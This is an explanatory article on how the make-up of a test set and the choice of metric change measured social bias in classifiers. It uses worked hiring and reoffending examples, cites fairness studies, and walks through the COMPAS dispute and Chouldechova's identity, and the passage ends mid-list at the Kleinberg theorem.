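# How test-set balance and the choice of metric change findings of social bias in classifiers

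## What a bias measurement consists of

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, such as biographies into occupations or photographs of skin lesions into "malignant" and "benign". Researchers measure a classifier's social bias by comparing its results on groups of people who differ in a protected attribute such as sex or race. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) ran an occupation classifier on its original test data and measured its precision (for example, the share of people labelled "nurse" who really were nurses). Precision favoured women more strongly the larger women's share of the occupation, with a correlation of 0.71. When they ran the same classifier on data with as many women as men in every occupation, the correlation was −0.80 if they had balanced the data by repeating examples and −0.89 if they had balanced it by removing some.

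Only the test data differed, and other metrics, such as the true positive rate, hardly changed. Explaining this requires looking at the parts of a bias measurement: the counts, the chosen rate, the rule for comparing groups, and the test set that supplies the examples.

### Counts and rates

Developers fit a classifier to a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, and check it on a test set, a separate collection not used for fitting. Each test example has a true label, the class that the people who compiled the data considered correct. This label may be a biopsy result for a skin lesion, or a past manager's opinion of a job applicant. Any prejudice in the manager's opinion becomes part of the "true" label, and comparing the classifier's predictions with that label cannot reveal it.

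Take a hypothetical classifier that screens job applications. The positive class is "qualified", and everyone whom the classifier labels positive gets an interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, labelled positive (true positives, TP) | 21 | 96 |
| Qualified, labelled negative (false negatives, FN) | 9 | 24 |
| Unqualified, labelled positive (false positives, FP) | 7 | 16 |
| Unqualified, labelled negative (true negatives, TN) | 63 | 64 |
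| All applicants | 100 | 200 |

The four counts for one group make up its confusion matrix. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) defines six common fairness measures using only eight such counts, four per group.

A group's base rate is the share of its test examples that truly belong to the positive class. Here it is 0.30 for women (30 of 100) and 0.60 for men (120 of 200). The base rate depends only on the test set, so it is the same for any classifier. Five other rates describe this classifier's predictions.

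| Rate | Calculation | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 21/30 = 0.70 | 96/120 = 0.80 | −0.10 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 7/70 = 0.10 | 16/80 = 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 21/28 = 0.75 | 96/112 = 0.86 | −0.11 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 28/100 = 0.28 | 112/200 = 0.56 | −0.28 |
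| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 84/100 = 0.84 | 160/200 = 0.80 | +0.04 |

The classifier is more accurate for women than for men overall, although it is less accurate for qualified women than for qualified men. This is because 70 of the 100 women are unqualified, and it classifies 63 of those 70 correctly.

Many classifiers first produce a score and then turn it into a label with a cut-off, so all five rates depend on where the cut-off lies. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

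### Three conditions and the harms they track

In this section, A is a person's group, Y is the true label (1 if positive) and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the classifier labels positive, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Most bias metrics measure how far a classifier is from meeting one of three conditions, each of which must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

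- Independence, or demographic parity, is Ŷ ⊥ A. Predictions have the same distribution in every group, so selection rates match: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). A violation means that one group gets fewer of the interviews or loans relative to its size, whatever the true labels.
- Separation, or equalized odds, is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Predictions have the same distribution in every group once the true label is fixed: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 (equal TPRs) and y = 0 (equal FPRs). A violation means that one group bears more of the classifier's mistakes.
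- Sufficiency is Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. A given prediction means the same thing, on average, in every group: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for both values of ŷ. For yes-or-no predictions it also goes by the name predictive parity, and it includes equal precision. A violation means that whoever acts on the label will be wrong more often about one group than about another.

The TPR half of separation is called equal opportunity, and Orgad and Belinkov illustrate it with a system that filters CVs. If the TPR gap favours men, the system overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. They add that an employer might tolerate an FPR gap more readily, since it denies no qualified person an interview. When a positive label brings a penalty, as when a classifier predicts that someone will reoffend, the FPR gap is what harms innocent people.

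The same counts can suggest bias against one group under separation and against another under sufficiency. In the screening example, the classifier rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, which looks like bias against women. But 9 of the 72 women it rejects are qualified (about 13%), compared with 24 of the 88 men (27%), so a rejection is more often a mistake when the applicant is a man.

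Equal accuracy fits none of the three conditions well. Brzezinski and colleagues classify it under independence, but it depends on the true labels, which independence does not use.

### From many results to one number

With two groups and one rate, the simplest summary is the signed gap, which shows which group the difference favours. A ratio gives the difference in relative terms. The TPR gap and the FPR gap in the example are both −0.10, but the ratios are 0.88 and 0.50, so the FPR difference looks far larger as a ratio. The ratio also depends on whether it compares interviews or rejections. A qualified woman is 0.88 times as likely as a qualified man to get an interview and 1.5 times as likely to be rejected. The 80 per cent rule, a threshold from debates about disparate impact (neutral-looking practices that disadvantage one group more than another), requires a ratio of at least 0.8.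 This classifier meets that threshold on TPR but not on selection rate, where the ratio is 0.50.

Brzezinski and colleagues prefer differences to ratios because differences stay between −1 and 1 and run into division by zero less often. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of models that judge whether two photographs show the same face, notes that a tiny absolute difference produces a huge ratio when the best-off group's error rate is close to zero. For example, error rates of 0.0001 and 0.002 differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, but the second is twenty times the first. Dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates gives a steadier figure.

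More groups or more classes mean more gaps to combine. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, describe the task as two steps: combine the groups' results within each class, then combine the classes. Many of the formulas in use at either step are cases of the generalised mean,

M_p = ((v₁^p + v₂^p + … + v_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where the v's are the numbers to combine and p sets how heavily the large ones count. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, with p = 2 the quadratic mean, and as p grows without limit it approaches the largest value. Suppose one model has absolute gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.14 in three classes, and another has 0.07 in all three. The averages are 0.06 and 0.07, so the model with the single large gap looks fairer. The quadratic means are 0.08 and 0.07, and the order flips. Neither exponent is wrong; a higher one expresses the view that one severe gap is worse than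 several mild ones. Han and colleagues ask researchers to report such choices with their reasons, together with a table of how classes and groups combine in the data.

Another option is to report only the score of the worst-off group, here women's TPR of 0.70. Making the classifier worse for other groups can't improve this score. If the classifier missed more qualified men, so that men's TPR also fell to 0.70, the gap would disappear without any benefit to women, but the worst-group score would stay the same.

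For occupations, Orgad and Belinkov report the sum of the absolute gaps and the correlation between the gap in each occupation and women's share of that occupation in the training set. The correlation measures whether the gaps follow the existing division of labour. If women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of three occupations, gaps of −0.10, 0 and +0.10 give a sum of 0.20 and a correlation of 1. Gaps a tenth of that size give a sum of 0.02 and the same correlation. If women trail by 0.10 in all three occupations, the sum is 0.30 and the correlation is undefined because the gaps do not vary. The swing from 0.71 to −0.89 therefore reflects a change in the pattern across occupations and does not show how large the gaps are.

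*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that chance inflates most of these summaries on average, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups, especially when some groups are small. For the variance across groups, the paper derives that the expected value equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' results. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in every group and each group has 50 test examples, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, which is a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points across groups that do not truly differ. The paper proposes an estimator that subtracts this noise. On one real dataset, an apparently significant disparity was no longer significant after this correction.

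### What the test set contributes

People use the word "balance" for several properties of a test set that can vary separately.

- The groups' sizes: 100 women and 200 men in the screening example.
- The overall class mix: 150 of the 300 applicants are qualified, exactly half.
- Each group's base rate: 0.30 for women and 0.60 for men.
- Other features on which the groups' examples differ, such as age, education or, with medical images, the camera.

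Test sets with the same group sizes and class mix can have different base rates. The same 100 women, 200 men and 150 qualified applicants could include 80 qualified women and 70 qualified men, giving base rates of 0.80 for women and 0.35 for men. Groups with equal base rates can still differ in other features, such as age. To compare women with men in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) also included equal numbers of patients below and above 60 in each sex. Otherwise, a difference between the sexes might have been due to age.

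A representative test set has the same make-up as the population the classifier will be used on. A test set is balanced within classes if each true class contains the same number of examples from every group, and fully balanced if every combination of group and true class has the same number of examples. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, call these conditional balance and joint balance, and distinguish both from having only equal group sizes. Subsampling removes examples to reach the intended make-up, while oversampling repeats them.

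| Test set | Qualified women / men | Unqualified women / men | Base rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 30 / 120 | 70 / 80 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
| Equal group sizes, subsampled | 30 / 60 | 70 / 40 | 0.30 / 0.60 |
| Balanced within classes, subsampled | 30 / 30 | 70 / 70 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Balanced within classes, oversampled | 120 / 120 | 80 / 80 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Fully balanced, subsampled | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

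Making the groups equal in size doesn't change the gap between their base rates. Balancing within classes makes the base rates equal, at 0.30 with subsampling or 0.60 with oversampling, so two researchers can both balance the same data within classes and get quite different test sets. Subsampling also discards 100 of the 300 applicants, which adds noise. Oversampling counts each of the 30 qualified women four times, but the resulting 120 entries provide no more evidence than the original 30.

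Reweighting uses every example once but counts some more than others, so that the groups match on a chosen feature. Giving each qualified woman a weight of 2.5 and each qualified man a weight of 0.625 makes each group count as 75 people. Weighting the unqualified applicants in the same way brings both base rates to 0.50.

### Balancing the test set or the training set

All of these procedures also work on training data, but changing the training data produces a different classifier, while changing the test set only affects how the same classifier is measured. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because developers often create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random, which gives both the same make-up.

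Raumanns and colleagues separated the effect of the training data from that of the test set. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on seven mixes of patients, from all male to all female. For each random split of the data, they tested every classifier on the same set, balanced by sex and diagnosis. A standard classifier trained only on men had a clearly higher AUC for men, and one trained only on women did better for women, by a smaller margin. When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, AUC was about equal for the two sexes. Because the test set stayed the same, the training data must account for these shifts. The researchers note that their balanced test set is for detecting bias, and that predicting real-world performance would require a representative one.

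*Balancing out Bias* shows that balancing the training data can reduce both the TPR gap and accuracy. On a fixed test set of biographies, an ordinary occupation classifier had an accuracy of 82.3% and a TPR gap of 16.0 points (the quadratic mean over occupations). Training with equal group sizes reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. Balancing groups within each class reduced the gap to 9.7 points and accuracy to 79.4%, and full balance reduced them to 7.4 points and 74.7%.

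More recent work finds that balancing the training data does not always help. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, varied one group's share of a fixed amount of training data from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not that data included any, whereas a skin-lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source. They argue that a group's share matters more when the model's internal representations already separate the groups more. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, use causal analysis and similarly caution that balanced training data often fail to remove the unwanted dependence between group and outcome, and can interfere with other remedies.

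## Which metrics move when the test mix changes

Every metric in the screening example depends on how the classifier labels examples of each true class and on how many examples of each class each group has. Changing the test set alters only those counts. Writing the metrics as formulas separates the two factors and shows which results will change.

### Three formulas

Suppose a group has n test examples and a base rate of p, so that pn examples are positive and (1 − p)n are negative. The classifier labels a share TPR of the positives and a share FPR of the negatives as positive. The counts are then TP = pn·TPR, FP = (1 − p)n·FPR and TN = (1 − p)n·(1 − FPR). Putting them into the definitions and cancelling n gives:

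- Accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)
- Selection rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR
- Precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

For the women in the screening example, with p = 0.30, TPR = 0.70 and FPR = 0.10, the formulas give 0.84, 0.28 and 0.75, as before.

All three contain p, so they can change even when the classifier's decision on every applicant stays the same. TPR and FPR do not contain p. If the classifier correctly classifies 70% of the qualified women, it will on average correctly classify 70% of any random subset of them. The same holds when qualified women are repeated at random or all given the same extra weight. Adding or removing unqualified women does not change this rate.

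Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that P(X | Y, A), the distribution of the features X within each group and true class, stays the same while the groups' base rates change. They prove that any score computed from those features then keeps its distribution within each group and class, so each group's AUC stays the same, as do its TPR and FPR at every cut-off. On synthetic data, their measure of the separation gap stayed near 0.03 however far they shifted the base rates, while the selection-rate gap grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, reach the same conclusion about models' internal representations. They name deliberate up- or downsampling of evaluation data as a common source of base-rate shifts.

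The formulas also show how strongly each metric responds. When p rises by 0.1, accuracy changes by 0.1 × (TPR − (1 − FPR)), so it does not change if the classifier is equally good at recognising both classes. Selection rate changes by 0.1 × (TPR − FPR), so it follows the base rate more closely when the classifier is better. In the screening example, a perfect classifier would select 30% of the women and 60% of the men, a gap of −0.30, but would have no gap on a fully balanced version of the same data. Precision, by contrast, depends less on the base rate as the classifier makes fewer errors, because, as *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out, the base rate enters such measures through error terms.

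The actual screening classifier has TPR − FPR = 0.60 for both sexes. Its selection-rate gap of −0.28 is therefore the sum of 0.60 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.18 from the base rates and −0.10 from the difference in FPR. Full balancing removes the −0.18 and leaves the −0.10. Asiaee and Aryan show that a classifier with equal selection rates on one test mix will generally lose that equality on another, unless it is uninformative or the two groups' base rates shift in exactly the right proportion.

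Equal base rates in the test set also hide the errors that equal selection rates (demographic parity) would cause. Parikh and colleagues cite a known bound. If a classifier selects the same share of two groups, the groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For the applicants as collected, that sum is at least 0.30. On a fully balanced test set, the bound falls to zero, and demographic parity appears compatible with perfect accuracy.

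### A precision gap that changes direction

In this invented example, a classifier has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 for women, and a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.004 for men.

| Test set | Precision, women | Precision, men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates of 10% for women and 1% for men | 0.83 | 0.67 | +0.16 |
| Base rates of 5% for both | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.21 |

In the first test set, 100 of the 1,000 women are positives. The classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly labels 18 of the other 900 women as positive, so its precision for women is 90/108, or 0.83. Only 10 of the 1,000 men are positives. The classifier finds 8 of them and wrongly labels about 4 of the other 990 men as positive, so its precision for men is about 0.67. Precision is lower for men, even though a smaller share of their negatives is mislabeled, because they have so few true positives that 4 false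 positives make up about a third of their positive labels.

Rewriting the precision formula in terms of odds makes the reversal easier to see:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR].

The second factor is 45 for women and 200 for men. When both groups have the same base rate, whether 5% or 50%, the first factor is the same for both, so men have higher precision. Women have higher precision on the first test set only because their odds of being positive, 1 to 9, are eleven times the men's. If women's base rate stays at 10%, men have higher precision once their own base rate passes about 2.4%.

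Both results are correct. The first describes how often someone acting on a positive label would be right in a population with base rates of 10% and 1%. The second describes a population in which women and men are equally likely to be positive, which may not exist.

### Two models that change places

Accuracy can reverse a comparison between models in the same way. These two models are also invented.

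| | Model A, women / men | Model B, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.80 |
| True negative rate (1 − FPR) | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Accuracy with base rates of 20% for women and 60% for men | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.816 |
| Size of the accuracy gap | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy with base rates of 50% for both | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Size of the accuracy gap | 0 | 0.03 |

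A developer who wants the smaller accuracy gap would choose B on the first test set and A on the second. Model A is equally accurate for women and men with the same true label. But it recognises positives better than negatives, and women have fewer positives on the first test set, so their overall accuracy is lower. Model B performs differently for the two sexes, with a TPR gap of 0.10 in women's favour, but on the first test set its differences happen to cancel out.

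A classifier with a smaller gap between women and men can still be less accurate for both, as A is compared with B on the balanced test set. B has the better worst-group score on both test sets.

### When true and false positive rates move too

TPR and FPR stay fixed only in expectation. When a group is small, the rates measured on a single random draw can differ from their expected values by several percentage points. This noise averages out in signed gaps, but Lum and colleagues showed that it inflates absolute gaps.

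This probably explains part of a result in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight methods for reducing bias in language models' predictions of people's incomes. The test sets had 512 people each, some with equal numbers from every combination of group and class and others drawn at random. On the random sets, the absolute selection-rate gap was 138.4% larger on average, as expected from the formula, but the absolute TPR gap was also 49.7% larger. A set balanced by sex and income contains 128 high-earning women. They make up less than 4% of the underlying census data, so a random set contains fewer than 20, which makes their TPR very noisy.

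Having more than two classes creates a different problem, because the negatives are then a mixture of classes. In occupation data, the negatives for "nurse" are all the people in other jobs. Suppose a classifier mistakes 1% of female teachers and 10% of female physicians for nurses. If women's negatives are 80% teachers and 20% physicians, the FPR for women is 2.8%. If balancing makes the two jobs equally common, the FPR rises to 5.5%, although the classifier is no more likely to mistake a given teacher or physician for a nurse. TPR is unaffected, since the positives for "nurse" are all nurses.

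The effect can be small in practice. When Orgad and Belinkov balanced their biography dataset, the sum of the absolute FPR gaps stayed at 0.08 with both oversampling and subsampling. The sum for TPR changed from 2.35 on the original data to 2.41 and 2.38 on the balanced versions, but these changes were not statistically significant.

A more serious limit is that the rule holds only if balancing keeps the same mix of easy and hard cases within each class. Suppose 15 of the 30 qualified women have conventional careers and a TPR of 0.90, while the other 15 have unusual careers and a TPR of 0.50. Their combined TPR is 0.70. If the people compiling a new test set keep only applications with complete employment records, and 20 of every 30 qualified women who remain have conventional careers, the TPR rises to 0.77.

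Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe how a change in prosecution could produce such a selection. In their example, prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences, mostly among black people, and a risk classifier correctly labels the newly arrested as low risk. The policy harms black people, yet it lowers the FPR for black defendants because it adds defendants who do not reoffend without adding any false positives. If 20 of 100 black defendants who do not reoffend were false positives before, and the policy adds another 100 whom the classifier labels negative, the FPR drops from 20% to 10%.

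It is often hard to know whether a change in base rates has also changed the mix of cases within each class. One of Parikh and colleagues' examples of a pure change in base rates is revising diagnostic criteria to fit one group better. But the new criteria may well bring in patients with milder or less typical disease, which would also change the TPR for that group. In a diagram in the same paper, ill patients in one group have more severe disease than ill patients in the other, so including equal numbers from each group would not make the two groups' ill patients comparable.

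### Comparing a group with everyone

The gaps discussed so far compare one group directly with another. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) classify the metrics used in language research by what they compare, and find several that compare each group with a "background", often the whole test set. When the background is the whole test set, it includes the group being measured, and its score is weighted towards the scores of larger groups.

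With two groups, the effect has a simple form. Let w be women's share of the examples that the rate depends on, which means the positives for TPR and the negatives for FPR. Then

women's rate − pooled rate = (1 − w) × (women's rate − men's rate).

In the screening data as collected, women are 30 of the 150 qualified applicants, so w = 0.20. The pooled TPR is 0.78; women's TPR is 0.08 below it and men's is 0.02 above it. With 30 qualified applicants of each sex, the pooled TPR is 0.75, and women's and men's TPRs are each 0.05 away from it. The direct gap between women and men is 0.10 in both cases. Comparing each group with the pooled rate therefore makes a small group look more exceptional than a large one.

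Adding up both groups' absolute distances gives 0.10 either way, so with two groups the sum doesn't depend on the test mix. With three or more groups, it can. Czarnowska and colleagues list the "false positive equality difference", which adds up each group's absolute distance from the overall FPR. If three groups have FPRs of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40, the sum is 0.40 when they have equally many negatives, and 0.54 when the third group has 80% of the negatives and the other two have 10% each. A group whose FPR lies between two others can also move from above the overall FPR to below it as the mix changes.

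Researchers can avoid this by comparing groups in pairs or against an average that weights every group equally. Pooling affects AUC as well as simple rates. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that an AUC computed on a mixture of one group's examples and pooled examples shifts with the class mix, although the AUC computed on each group alone does not.

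### One threshold, different error rates

A gap in TPR or FPR between two groups can arise even when the classifier's scores are exactly correct probabilities and everyone faces the same cut-off. The gap is therefore not necessarily a property of the classifier alone, even though it persists when examples are randomly resampled within each class to rebalance the test set.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example about police searches. Officers can easily tell apart two types of white driver, those with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and those with a 75% chance. For black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race, so searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50% of the time. This success rate is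 the precision of the decision to search. It is lower for black drivers even though officers apply the same threshold to both groups, and such a gap would normally suggest that officers search black drivers on weaker evidence.

Whether officers apply one standard depends on how they treat drivers whose risk is close to the search threshold, but precision averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far from it. Ian Ayres discussed this problem, called infra-marginality, in detail in 2002. Simoiu and colleagues construct a case in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with success rates of 39% and 44%. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, which would mean discrimination against the first, but they fit thresholds of 30% and 25% equally well, which would mean discrimination against the second.

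TPR and FPR have the same weakness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) retells an example about thieves, in which professionals have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10% chance. A classifier labels professionals as future reoffenders and amateurs as safe. One group has a base rate of 0.83 and is about 91% professionals, and another has a base rate of 0.17 and is about 9% professionals. The classifier's FPR is 53% in the first group and 1% in the second. Just over half of the people in the first group who do not reoffend are professionals, so the classifier wrongly labels them as future reoffenders.

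The review takes this as evidence that metrics based on the confusion matrix need equal base rates, but equalizing them in the test set would not close the gaps between the groups. Random sampling within each class would leave the FPRs at 53% and 1%, and the TPRs at 99% and 47%. It would also change precision, the only rate that was equal in the two groups. Precision is 0.90 in both groups on the original data, since every positive label goes to a professional. With base rates of 0.50, it would be about 0.65 in the first group and 0.98 in the second.

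TPR and FPR can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 90% and half a risk of 10%, while another group is split equally between 60% and 40%. Both base rates are 50%. With accurate scores and a cut-off of 50%, the first group has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, and the second has 0.60 and 0.40. The rates differ because outcomes in the second group are harder to predict from the information in the scores.

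Corbett-Davies and Goel build a general objection on this. If risk distributions differ, equal error rates usually require different cut-offs for different groups, so that two people with the same risk receive different decisions. They think it is often fairer to estimate risk as well as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. (Unequal base rates also make most fairness conditions incompatible for imperfect classifiers, a conflict best known from the prediction of reoffending.)

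How far the objection excuses an error-rate gap depends on where the scores come from. Members of the second group above may be hard to predict because their lives are less predictable, or because the developers collected less useful information about them. Error rates alone don't show which. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be right on average for every group while the bank still rejects creditworthy minority applicants who live in areas with many defaults. Faulty labels can also mislead. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same offence, a score that accurately predicts arrests overstates how much crime black people commit.

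Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine the best possible predictors under several assumptions about how group, features and label relate. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups under any of these assumptions. Comparing people who share a true label removes the difference only if the features of each class have the same distribution in every group and the model does not use group membership. The researchers therefore recommend also comparing people with similar features or similar scores, depending on what is known about how the data arose. A TPR or FPR gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause.

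### Sensitivity of each metric

The table below gives the expected effect on signed gaps, assuming random sampling within each group and class. "Group sizes" means growing or shrinking groups while keeping their base rates the same. "Class mix" means removing the same fraction of one class from every group. "Group base rates" means changing one group's base rate relative to another's. Removing the same fraction of negatives from every group multiplies the odds of being positive by the same factor in each, so a precision gap can change size but not direction. Brzezinski and colleagues rate TPR and FPR gaps as sensitive to class mix, but they study how a metric's values spread over all possible confusion matrices, not how the gaps change for one classifier.

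| Gap | Group sizes | Class mix | Group base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, between groups | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| FPR, between groups, two classes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| FPR, between groups, many classes | Fixed | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| AUC, computed within each group | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Accuracy, between groups | Fixed | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Selection rate, between groups | Fixed | Can reverse | Can reverse |
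| Precision, between groups, two classes | Fixed | Changes size, keeps direction | Can reverse |
| TPR or FPR, group against pooled rate, two classes | Changes size; can reverse with three or more groups | Fixed | Changes size; can reverse with three or more groups |

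## Predicting reoffending: one dataset, two opposite verdicts

The best-known dispute over which gaps count as bias concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), used the same data to argue that it was not. Both sides' main figures were consistent. Three years later, an economist found an error in the data that had changed the test mix.

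### The score and the Broward County data

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, where 1–4 counts as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. A proprietary formula calculates them from administrative records and a questionnaire. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questionnaire's 137 inputs describe a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. It matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, with an error rate of about 4% in a sample of 400. It counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. It also merged "medium" and "high" into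 a single "higher risk" label, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies give both more attention than low scores.

The main comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
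| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |

### Two readings of the same table

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended. Among those who did not, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk (the false negative rate, or 1 − TPR). Both differences put Black defendants at a disadvantage, and both violate separation.

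Northpointe looked at precision, the share of defendants labelled higher risk who reoffended, which was similar for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%). The company argued that ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", and that even an unbiased score should be expected to produce different error rates when groups have different score distributions.

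Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers independent of the company, sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested calibration, which extends sufficiency from labels to scores by requiring that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. In a slightly smaller version of the data, reoffending rates for Black and white defendants were 35% and 29% at low risk, 56% and 53% at medium risk, and 75% and 73% at high risk. AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants.

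The two readings are easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black, higher-risk defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of non-reoffenders who were labeled higher-risk. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) did not reoffend, so the share is higher for white defendants.

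Northpointe also objected to the cut-off. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was starker when only "high" scores counted as positive, because Black non-reoffenders were then three times as likely as white ones to get the label, rather than twice. The ratio does increase, but the rates are then 16% and 5%, so the difference between them shrinks from 21 percentage points to 11.

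### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sets of figures fit together. Take one group and write its false positive rate as a product of three ratios:

FPR = FP / negatives = (positives / negatives) × (FP / TP) × (TP / positives).

The first ratio is the odds of being positive, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. The last is the TPR. The middle one compares wrong positive labels with right ones, so it equals (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. Therefore

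FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is the odds form of the precision formula, solved for FPR. It holds for any confusion matrix, however the classifier works. The base rates in ProPublica's data are 0.51 for Black and 0.39 for white defendants, which gives:

- Black defendants: 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23

At a given precision, the ratio of FPR to TPR rises with the base rate, unless the classifier makes no false positives. Two groups with different base rates but the same precision therefore cannot match on both FPR and TPR. Given the groups' different base rates, the nearly equal precision that Northpointe found practically guaranteed some gap in error rates, so it does not refute ProPublica's finding.

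In the identity, the size of that gap depends on TPR and precision as well as base rates. The FPR is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. This ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher TPR for Black defendants and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for Black defendants. With equal precision and equal TPRs, the ratio would have been 1.63.

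Developers can choose which condition to give up. If they lowered the FPR for Black defendants to 0.23 while holding precision at the white defendants' 0.59, the identity would require a TPR of 0.32, so the score would miss about two thirds of Black reoffenders. If Black defendants instead had the same TPR and FPR as white defendants, precision would be 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants, and a judge would have reason to read the same label differently depending on race. Chouldechova thinks equal error rates may be preferable in some cases, and notes that separate cut-offs for each group can achieve them.

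The identity also reveals a mistake in ProPublica's technical response, which compared likelihood ratios (TPR divided by FPR) because they do not depend on the base rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own data, 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with higher scores. The claim would hold on a fully balanced test set, where precision would be 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Balancing the Broward data would change the precision gap (Black minus white) from +0.04 to −0.07 without changing any predictions.

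### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related one for scores that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, for example, 30% are positives.
- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
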